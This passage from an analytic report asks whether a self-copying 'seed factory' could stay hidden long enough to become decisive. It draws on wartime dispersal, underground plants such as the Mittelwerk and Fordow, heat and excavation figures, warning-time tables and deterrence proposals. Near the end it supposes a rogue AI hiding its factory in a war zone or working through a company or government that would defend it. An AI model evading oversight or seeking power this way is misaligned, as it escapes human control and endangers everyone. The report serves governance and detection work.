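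According to one German industry leader, scattered plants needed about 20% more workers because more people had to move, inspect and keep track of parts. Each site also needed its own tools and stock of materials, and there were too few experienced managers for all the sites.

German aircraft production still rose in early 1944. In Outlook India's *Corporate Power*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, later credited the relocation of plants and more determined management. The aircraft report instead attributes the increase to plans made six to nine months earlier and to factories that had at least twice the capacity they needed, because most worked a single shift. Germany could therefore waste some capacity and still raise output. A seed factory trying to double every year would have no such spare capacity, because it would already be running its machines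 as hard as it could.

Dispersal eventually failed because parts had to travel between sites, sometimes for hundreds of kilometres. Once bombing had wrecked the railways, even factories that bombers could not find ran out of parts to assemble. By the end of the war, German planners were trying to bring production back together, either underground or in concrete bunkers. Two bunkers of about 93,000 square metres each were half finished.

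Japan dispersed its aircraft-engine plants later and with worse results. It began only when bombers were already destroying them, and the tunnels, roads and power connections were not ready. Engine output, already falling because of metal shortages, then fell steeply, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey (1945).

### Factories in tunnels

British bombers attacked the German rocket research station at Peenemünde in August 1943. Germany then moved production of the V-2 rocket into a mountain near Nordhausen that already contained unfinished tunnels. This plant, the Mittelwerk, had two main tunnels joined by 46 cross-tunnels, like the rungs of a ladder, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp in Depth*.

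The workers were mostly concentration camp prisoners. More than 10,000 of them dug for over six months, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor*, and many slept in the tunnels and did not see daylight for months. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Slave Labor Built V-Weapons* estimates that 60,000 prisoners worked on V-weapons and 20,000 of them died.

Rocket production began in January 1944, about five months after the raid. This was quick for an underground factory, and it was possible because the tunnels were already partly there and the SS was willing to work prisoners to death. The Mittelwerk made just under 700 rockets in its best month, short of its target of 900, and roughly 6,000 in all. The Allies learned where it was during 1944 but did not put it out of action from the air, and it kept working until shortly before American troops arrived in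 April 1945.

Other companies had more trouble moving underground. Junkers lost three months of output when it moved engine production into the north end of the same tunnels. Daimler-Benz moved a machine shop into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, and production at the engine plant it supplied recovered to only 70% of the earlier rate. Damp made precision work in the mine almost impossible, and falling rock killed workers. The mine also took its electricity from local power stations, which bombers could still hit.

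The managers concluded that an underground plant needed at least its own power, water, forge and foundry, and should do its own assembly, which in effect meant much higher closure. Without these, "working underground is a hopeless undertaking".

Messerschmitt compared a forest plant with an underground one at the Survey's request.

| | Forest plant at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
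| Productive floor space | 5,600 m² | 2,500 m² of a planned 4,200 |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost (reichsmarks) | 700,000 | 4.1 million |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | None |

Even if finishing Kematen had cost nothing more, its productive space would have cost about eight times as much per square metre as Gauting's. The forest plant was hidden but not protected, so its workers still had to stop whenever bombers came near.

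Costs like these would slow a seed factory's growth. If buildings make up a fifth of its capital and cost four times as much underground, the factory needs 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 times as much capital for the same output. (The cost ratio should be lower than eight because ordinary factory buildings cost more than wooden sheds.) A doubling time of one year would then become about 19 months, and twenty doublings would take 32 years instead of 20. Underground halls may be harder to see into, but spies and defectors would have 12 more years to reveal them.

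### The Cold War mountains

The Soviet Union built an underground factory at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. NTI's *Mining and Chemical Combine (GKhK)* dates the complex to 1953. It had three underground reactors, which started up in 1958, 1961 and 1963, and a plant that separated plutonium from used fuel.

Some 27,000 prisoners worked on the reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They removed several million cubic metres of rock and laid more than a million cubic metres of concrete. The last reactor ran until April 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia starts decommissioning plutonium-producing reactor*. Heavy industry can therefore operate inside a mountain for decades if a state is willing to pay for it.

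The mountain protected the reactors better than it concealed the complex. According to Rosatom's *Plant inside the Mountain*, workers cut into the hillside along the Yenisei river for a railway and a road, and used the excavated rock to build them. The reactors took their cooling water from the river.

China dispersed its industry on a much larger scale. In 1964, Mao Zedong feared war with the United States and thought too much of China's industry was near the coast. The programme that followed, the Third Front, built railways, steelworks and weapons plants in the inland mountains. It took about 40% of the national construction budget between 1964 and 1980, according to *Proletarian China*. *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity* (2020) describes how planners told project managers to put plants "near mountains" and "inside caves".

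Most historians agree with the economist Barry Naughton that the Third Front was an economic mistake, though Chris Bramall found that it raised living standards in Sichuan. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites the historian Covell Meyskens's estimate that about half the projects were economically viable. The rest were failures or military plants that are now obsolete.

The programme stayed secret for a long time, though mainly in name and purpose. Naughton, in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years*, recalls first seeing the term “Third Front” in a Chinese university library in 1982, 18 years after work began. Planners could keep the term out of newspapers, but satellites could still photograph a new steel town and three long railways.

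One of China's largest underground sites was Project 816, a plutonium plant in a valley near Chongqing. Planners chose the valley from about 90 candidates because it had thick mountains and plenty of cooling water. Some 60,000 soldiers began digging in 1967 and removed about 1.5 million cubic metres of rock. The government stopped the project in 1984, after spending 740 million yuan and completing about 85% of the construction. The plant never made any plutonium. By 1984, China had another source of plutonium and feared invasion much less.

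### Fordow

The Fordow uranium plant in Iran lies under roughly 80 to 90 metres of rock. It has two halls with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which probably need no more than a megawatt or two of power. Western governments revealed the plant in 2009, so by 2025 it was still protected by the rock but no longer secret.

On 22 June 2025, American B-2 aircraft dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs on Iran's Fordow plant. Each bomb weighs over 13 tonnes and can reportedly go through about 60 metres of ground. The plant is deeper than that, so the crews aimed at two of the ventilation shafts it needed to operate. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the first bomb at each shaft removed a concrete cap and the next ones went down the opening. An American officer had spent 15 years studying the site, including its rock, the spoil from its tunnels and its air shafts.

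Assessments of the damage differed from the start. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. In a leaked early assessment, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts estimated with low confidence that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months.

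These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because some describe the damage to particular buildings and others describe the delay to the whole programme. Iran could have lost Fordow completely and still have had uranium and centrifuges elsewhere. The rock that shielded the halls also hid the bomb damage from satellites, and inspectors could not go in to check.

They still could not in November 2026. A second war, which began on 28 February, had brought further strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Satellite images from the summer showed no sign of repairs at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported, but construction vehicles were going in and out of a newer tunnel complex known as Pickaxe Mountain.

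The location of Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site in Iran, is publicly known. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building work there in 2026 than at any earlier time. Hilotin (2026), in *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain*, reports that the images show new roads, stronger entrances and the removal of excavated rock. The images can't confirm an Israeli claim that Iran has moved centrifuges inside, and the site did not appear to be enriching uranium. Even the GBU-57 bunker-buster bomb might not destroy the site completely.

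Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there.

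Both cases suggest that a small plant could stay hidden if it didn't grow. They give less reason to think a seed factory could, because it would have to keep digging every year, and analysts have been able to see the digging at Pickaxe Mountain.

### Rock, power and heat

A seed factory that uses 1 gigawatt (GW) and doubles every year would have about 900,000 tonnes of machinery. If each square metre of floor holds a tonne of machines and the halls are eight metres high, the factory needs about 7 million cubic metres of space. That is nearly five times what the soldiers at Project 816 removed in 17 years. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the spoil would fill 11 million cubic metres, or four Great Pyramids. To double, the factory would have to excavate the same volume again the following year, in addition to mining ore.

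The estimate is probably too low. Daimler-Benz planned to put 2,500 machine tools in 46,000 square metres of its gypsum mine. If each weighed three tonnes, the load would have been only a sixth of a tonne per square metre, and a seed factory with the same spacing would need six times as much room as estimated.

The factory's 100-square-kilometre solar farm can't go underground, and an underground gas plant would need a pipeline, a large flow of air and an outlet for its exhaust. A nuclear reactor can go inside a mountain, as at Zheleznogorsk, but it produces about 3 GW of heat for every gigawatt of electricity.

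The factory also has to shed its waste heat. Smelting locks up some of the energy, because iron holds more chemical energy than its ore, and this might account for a seventh of the total in a factory made mostly of steel. Ignoring that, a 1 GW factory has to get rid of 1,000 megajoules every second. The flow of coolant it needs is

flow = heat / (heat capacity × temperature rise).

A cubic metre of water absorbs 4.18 megajoules for each degree it warms. If the water leaves 10 °C warmer than it came in, the factory needs 1,000 / (4.18 × 10) = 24 cubic metres a second to remove 1,000 megawatts of heat. A cubic metre of air absorbs only about 0.0012 megajoules per degree, so air cooling needs a far larger flow.

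| Cooling method for 1 GW | Temperature rise | Flow (m³ per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 °C | 24 |
| Water | 20 °C | 12 |
| Air | 20 °C | 42,000 |
| Air | 40 °C | 21,000 |
| Evaporating water | – | 0.4 |

Only a river, a large lake or the sea could supply 24 cubic metres of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The Yenisei carries around 3,000 cubic metres a second past Zheleznogorsk, so the warm water would heat the whole river by less than a tenth of a degree once it had mixed in. But a thermal satellite could detect the much warmer patch near the outlet.

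Cooling with air requires large openings. If air moves through the tunnels at 10 metres a second, a flow of 42,000 cubic metres a second needs an intake of 4,200 square metres, or a square hole 65 metres on each side, and an outlet at least as large. The ventilation at Zheleznogorsk moves several million cubic metres an hour. Five million cubic metres an hour, warmed by 20 °C, would carry away only about 33 megawatts (MW), so the reactors had to rely on the river for cooling.

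Evaporation uses much less water, but it would send 36,000 tonnes of vapour into the air every day, and on cold days the plume would be visible for kilometres.

Conduction through the rock can't remove the heat fast enough. Granite has a thermal conductivity of about 3 watts per metre per degree Celsius. If the halls are 100 metres down and 20 °C warmer than the surface, the rock conducts 3 × 20 / 100 = 0.6 watts per square metre. Removing a gigawatt this way would take about 1,700 square kilometres of halls, slightly more than the area of Greater London.

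All of these flows shrink in proportion to the factory's size. A 10 MW factory, with about 9,000 tonnes of machinery, needs a quarter of a cubic metre of water a second, as much as many ordinary sites use. Burial could therefore hide a seed factory best while it was small and already hard to recognise. It would help less with each doubling, because the pumps, outlets and spoil heaps would double too.

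### Scattering a seed factory

Splitting a factory into n equal sites makes each one 1/n of the original size. If observers can recognise only sites above a certain size, the whole industry can grow by a further log₂ n doublings before any site crosses that threshold. This gives 4.3 extra doublings for 20 sites and 8.2 for 300. After that, the owner has to keep opening sites to stay below the threshold. If the industry doubles every year, 300 sites must become 600 after one year and more than 9,000 after five.

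More sites also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose somebody has a 1% chance each year of identifying a given site. With 27 sites, the chance that at least one is identified within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or 24%. With 300 sites it is 95%. Smaller sites should be harder to identify, but to keep the overall risk the same, the chance of identifying each one would have to be about eleven times lower.

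This matters more for a secret programme than it did for Germany. The Allies already knew that Germany was making aircraft, and finding one plant did not reveal where the other 299 were. If the programme's existence is secret, finding one site may be enough to expose it, and following that site's lorries may lead to the others.

Splitting a factory across several sites would require many lorry trips between them. A million-tonne factory that doubles every year makes about 690,000 tonnes of machinery a year. If the material in each machine travels between sites three times before the machine is finished, that is about 230 lorry loads a day, which a single-site factory would move between its own buildings. Rail would need fewer trips, but its tracks would be easier to follow.

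Steel mills and chip plants are hard to scale down, so a scattered industry would have to either build many half-idle copies or send its parts to a few central plants that would be as conspicuous as before. Scattering also wouldn't reduce the total copper, power and ore the industry needs, so the effect on commodity markets would be the same.

Remote land has some of the same drawbacks. China's Third Front factories, in mountains far from the coast, were of little use until the country had built railways to them. Herd's other suggestion, going far from Earth, would put the machines beyond the reach of most inspectors. But the lunar plan by Metzger and colleagues would need at least 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon. Early-warning satellites detect large rocket launches by their heat, so other governments would know about the launches, though perhaps not their purpose. An industry on the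 Moon would also have to send machines or weapons back before it could be decisive on Earth.

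## Whether discovery would come in time

Other governments could notice a seed factory and still be too late to do anything about it. The time they have is

warning time = (N_d − N_r) × T.

N_d is the number of doublings from one tonne to a decisive size, N_r is the number from one tonne to the size at which others recognise the factory, and T is the doubling time.

Suppose that others recognise the factory once it uses 100 MW, the rough guess based on data centres, and that it becomes decisive when its mass reaches 13 Gt, after 33.6 doublings.

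1. A factory that doubles every year uses 1.1 kilowatts per tonne, so it reaches 100 MW at about 91,000 tonnes, after 16.5 doublings. The other 17.1 doublings take 17 years.
2. A factory that doubles every five weeks uses about 11.5 kilowatts per tonne and reaches 100 MW at 8,700 tonnes, after 13.1 doublings. It has 20.5 left, but they take only about two years.

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and smaller decisive sizes.

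| Decisive size | Doubling every year: recognised at 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW | Doubling every five weeks: recognised at 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Gt (the world's machinery) | 20 years | 17 years | 14 years | 27 months | 24 months | 20 months |
| 1.1 Gt (that of the United States) | 17 years | 14 years | 10 years | 23 months | 19 months | 16 months |
| 130 million tonnes | 14 years | 10 years | 7 years | 20 months | 16 months | 12 months |
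| 13 million tonnes | 10 years | 7 years | 4 years | 16 months | 12 months | 8 months |

Any delay in recognition must be subtracted from these figures. If analysts took three years, about the median delay for past secret plants, to understand a site that had passed 100 MW, they would still have 14 years in the slow case. In the fast case, the factory would have overtaken the world's machinery a year before they understood the site. Analysts would also have little history to study, since a 100-tonne seed that doubled every five weeks would reach 8,700 tonnes in 32 weeks.

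The fast case would also require much better energy sources than today's. A factory that speeds up as it grows is a harder case, because observers who projected its past growth rate forward would expect to have much more time than they really had. In the earlier example of a one-tonne seed whose doubling time falls from a year to five weeks, the factory would take about eight and a half years to reach 100 MW and only two more to reach 13 Gt.

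### How much capacity would be decisive?

An owner who puts the factory's output into weapons may not need to match the world's machinery. A 13-million-tonne factory that doubles every year can make 9 million tonnes of machinery a year. If it switched entirely to weapons, and a tonne of weapons took ten times as much work as a tonne of ordinary machines, it could make 900,000 tonnes of weapons a year, or 15,000 tanks of 60 tonnes each. That is probably several times what the world's tank factories build now, although other countries could convert civilian plants once they saw a reason to.

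A new kind of weapon could lower the target further. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of American machinery is 4.4 million tonnes. A factory recognised at 100 MW would reach that in under six years if it doubled annually, or in 45 weeks if it doubled every five weeks. But the Manhattan Project produced a weapon that nobody else had, and a factory full of ordinary machine tools could do the same only if a person or an AI had also designed such a weapon.

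A factory that copies existing designs would grow much faster than its technology improved, so a large lead in size might not bring a large lead in technology. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. This is presumably because economies have tended to double about every 30 years. But China has twice as much machinery as the United States, and nobody thinks its technology is 30 years ahead.

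Even parity might not be enough against nuclear weapons. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud expects them to remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines are very refined. A nuclear power that had fallen behind could also enlarge its arsenal. Gubrud thinks countries such as China and India could build tens of thousands of warheads in a decade or so, and the United States hundreds of thousands, with conventional technology alone.

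The same paper describes how a large industrial lead could weaken the deterrent. Self-copying machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population and build interceptors in almost any number. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could find ways to stop the United States from responding to an attack, and notes that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. In ten years, a factory recognised at 91,000 tonnes would grow to 93 million tonnes if it doubled annually. That is still less than 1% of the world's machinery, so a warhead programme begun when the factory was recognised might finish in time, but it would finish far too late if the factory doubled every five weeks.

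Rivals could also build their own factories. A country with a tenth of the world's machinery could set aside 1% of it, or 13 million tonnes, to make copies. If it learned the secret factory's methods and doubled equally fast, the ratio of their sizes would stay fixed, so the secret factory would stay ahead only if it had passed 13 million tonnes before the rival started. After recognition at 100 MW, the rival would therefore have about seven years to start if the secret factory doubled annually, or one year if it doubled every five weeks. In Binder's model, an existing economy needs about four years for its first doubling, which is less than the seven years available with annual doubling but more than the one year available with five-week doubling.

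### Could a group grow alone?

Herd's scenario in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* favours the most ruthless actor. Herd compares it to a prisoner's dilemma that many AGI owners play only once. Everyone would be safer if they all held back, but the first to attack probably wins. A decent owner is unlikely to begin by ordering an AI to hide and build a robot army, so the first to do it may have few scruples. Herd also thinks attack is physically easier than defence, because setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one.

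A reader objected that the two halves of this argument conflict. If the first attack wins, a responsible owner could also act first and prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Herd replied that this might be possible but bloody, and that cautious people would put it off. He later concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop others anyway, before many had the technology. In that case, there might never be many owners free to hide factories.

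The ruthless owner's advantage also depends on how fast the factory grows. If it doubles every year and others recognise it at 100 MW, the owner has to protect it for another 17 years before it matches the world's machinery. In the early years the owner has almost nothing to attack with, so being willing to attack first helps little.

Yudkowsky's self-sufficient group would compound its gains without sharing them, but he also pointed out that machines that copy themselves don't automatically give their owners an advantage in weapons. The group would still have to design weapons and a way to govern the people it conquers, and a week's lead in copying might not be enough time for that.

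In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) doubts that a small group could improve its technology "quickly and at-first-quietly enough" to take over before anyone could stop it. No technology had yet allowed this. Historically, isolated regions grew more slowly than connected ones, because specialists who trade with each other improve faster than people who make everything themselves. Hanson thinks futurists tend to imagine a future of self-sufficient tribes because human minds evolved in such tribes.

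This is a strong argument against expecting an isolated factory to outgrow a world that has the same technology. It is weaker if only one group can replace human workers with robots, because that advantage might outweigh the loss of trade. Hanson later conceded something close to this in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, where he says that a local plant able to copy itself within a year could give the first commercial or military power to develop it a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on what manufacturing cost before, and its suddenness would depend on the copying time.

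If isolation slows the factory's growth, it lengthens the warning time. A factory that doubled every two years instead of every year would reach 100 MW at about 180,000 tonnes and take another 32 years to reach 13 Gt.

### Outgrowing everyone in the open

A country might not need to hide at all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because AI lets a country turn output into more labour. Its example uses the equation

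Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy with twice the output grows twice as fast.

Suppose two separate blocs start with 60 and 40 units of output. When the smaller has grown to 60, the larger has reached 120. By the time the smaller reaches 120, the larger's output is infinite according to the equation. Infinite output is impossible, but the example shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming without a secret factory or a war. If both blocs grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 60 to 40.

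The argument requires the leader, or its trading bloc, to start with more than half of world output, because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's by eight gives 73%.) The leader might also have to give up some trade, and it can't easily make everything itself. Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third for a while.

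The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that rivals would copy the technology. They can buy a robot, take it apart and learn from it. AI companies in the leading country would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would start out in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks a group that had staged a coup, or an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, might do so.

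Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, a large omission for anyone asking about warning time. Rivals would see open growth from the beginning, and the leader would succeed only if they did nothing effective about it for years. But the leader would not need a hidden site and would keep most of the benefits of trade. For a country that already leads in AI and industry, open growth therefore seems a more plausible route to dominance than a secret factory.

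### Growth that looks like ordinary business

A company could also grow in full view while hiding what it intends to do. In an appendix to the same Forethought article, one company outgrows the rest of the world. It first gains a monopoly on the best AI, then acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital. If that capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion for the rest of the world.

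Passing $400 trillion would take 8.6 doublings, or ten months at five weeks each and almost nine years at one year each. The company must keep its monopoly that long to succeed. Forethought originally thought monthly doubling soon after AGI was unlikely. It later added that AI might be far more capable than AGI by the time this mattered, which made the scenario more plausible. At either speed, the company would have to lobby hard against a government with obvious reasons to step in.

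Suppose the company openly owned 1.3 Gt of machinery, a tenth of the world's, before officials learned that its robots would obey one person's orders to seize power. It would need 3.3 more doublings to match the world's 13 Gt. Officials would have a little over three years to respond if the machinery doubled every year, or 17 weeks if it doubled every five weeks. They could have less time, because the owner might try to seize power before reaching 13 Gt.

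Officials could look for a company that reinvests almost everything, refuses outside audits of its control software or keeps workshops that could quickly switch to weapons. All of these can have innocent explanations. A fast-growing company has good reasons to reinvest, and most companies guard their software. The same problem arises with AI data centres in the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, where states that threaten to sabotage destabilising projects must be able to tell them from ordinary commercial ones.

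More openness might also make a race worse. *Information Hazards in AI Races* models competitors who can cut corners on safety to win. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities makes the race safer when winning matters less, but it is more dangerous than secrecy when winning is highly decisive, because competitors who learn that they are nearly level take greater risks. If a seed factory could bring world domination, publishing exact figures for each country's capacity might do harm, though rivals probably could not respond to a threat they knew nothing about.

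### States, companies and AI systems

A state with nuclear weapons can threaten to use them against anyone who attacks its factory, so 17 years of warning might change very little. Forethought's podcast also discusses whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, so that a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to build factories.

A company's own government could stop it within days, unless officials approve of the growth or have come to depend on it. If they protect the company, foreign governments face much the same problem as they would with a state-run factory.

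An AI acting alone might build its factory in a war zone, where it could go unnoticed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that observers may lack reliable information about AI systems in conflict zones, and that even if they notice something wrong, they may not be able to show that a rogue AI caused it. A war zone would be a poor place for a factory that needs years of steady power, and armed groups might loot the site. But the war could conceal the first few doublings, particularly if observers took the machines for one side's drone workshop.

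Once governments knew that an AI owned the factory, they would find it easier to act against the factory than if a state owned it. The AI would have no embassy, allies or legal claim to the land, and few governments would want the factory to survive. An AI might therefore prefer to work through a company or a government that would defend the machinery as its own.

### Would governments agree and act?

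States have acted at very different speeds after secret nuclear sites were discovered. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, within about six months of recognising it. The United States attacked Fordow in 2025, nearly 16 years after the plant was publicly announced. In that time, a factory that weighed 91,000 tonnes when recognised and doubled every year would have grown to about 5 Gt, more than a third of the world's machinery.

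Governments may also decide that acting is too dangerous. According to Gubrud, after the first Soviet nuclear test, American forces spent the 1950s ready to launch a massive pre-emptive strike if a major war seemed inevitable. They never launched one, and by 1962 both countries had missiles that could reach the other. Gubrud thinks that in a race between self-copying industries, an established power that saw a competitor catching up quickly might feel more pressure to attack while it still could.

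Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using this pressure as a deterrent, in a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on its data centres.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such a threat requires. States need clear limits that others can monitor, the ability to do enough damage, and the will to carry out the threat. They also need to know the breakout time, which is how long a rival would take to finish once it crossed the limit. The paper warns that governments are slow and may not develop methods of sabotage quickly enough.

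Critics doubt most of these conditions in the case of AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to see each other's progress than the proposal acknowledges, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage might fail to stop a project and that the huge stakes would make the balance unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway rather than let a rival gain an insurmountable lead.

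This kind of deterrence suits a seed factory better than software in one way, because a seed factory grows by adding buildings, machines and power lines. Analysts could completely miss an advance in software, but not a site that had reached 10 GW. Choosing a power limit would still be difficult. A ban on new sites above 100 MW would cover every large data centre and many smelters, while a limit high enough to exempt them would shorten the warning by several years.

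Sabotage would also have to do a great deal of damage. Destroying a share s of the machinery sets the factory back by

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − s)).

Destroying half the machines sets the owner back one doubling time, and destroying 90% sets the owner back 3.3. If the machines double every year, losing 90% of them is a delay of a little over three years. If they double every five weeks, the delay is 17 weeks, and attackers would have to destroy half the factory every five weeks just to stop it from growing. They might do better to hit its chip plants or power supply, which take longer to replace.

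*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that some states may be unable to sabotage a rival by cyberattack and may see few alternatives to military force. The paper also argues that an open race could itself escalate, so deterrence is not obviously more dangerous. If deterrence slows the race, everyone has more time to solve technical safety problems.

Governments could try to agree on limits before anyone builds a seed factory. Gubrud thinks that if countries let inspectors in, the inspectors could verify that no country was making weapons on a huge scale or preparing factories to do so. Gubrud also thinks such an agreement would be much easier to reach before a confrontation. Herd places some hope in a few AGI owners acting together, or in leaders seeing the danger for themselves after talking to a superhuman AI.

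Countries would be strongly tempted to break an agreement to hold back their growth. In the interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that competition makes such restraint unstable. After five years, a country that kept to 3% annual growth would be 16% larger, while one that doubled every year, secretly or openly, would be 32 times as large.
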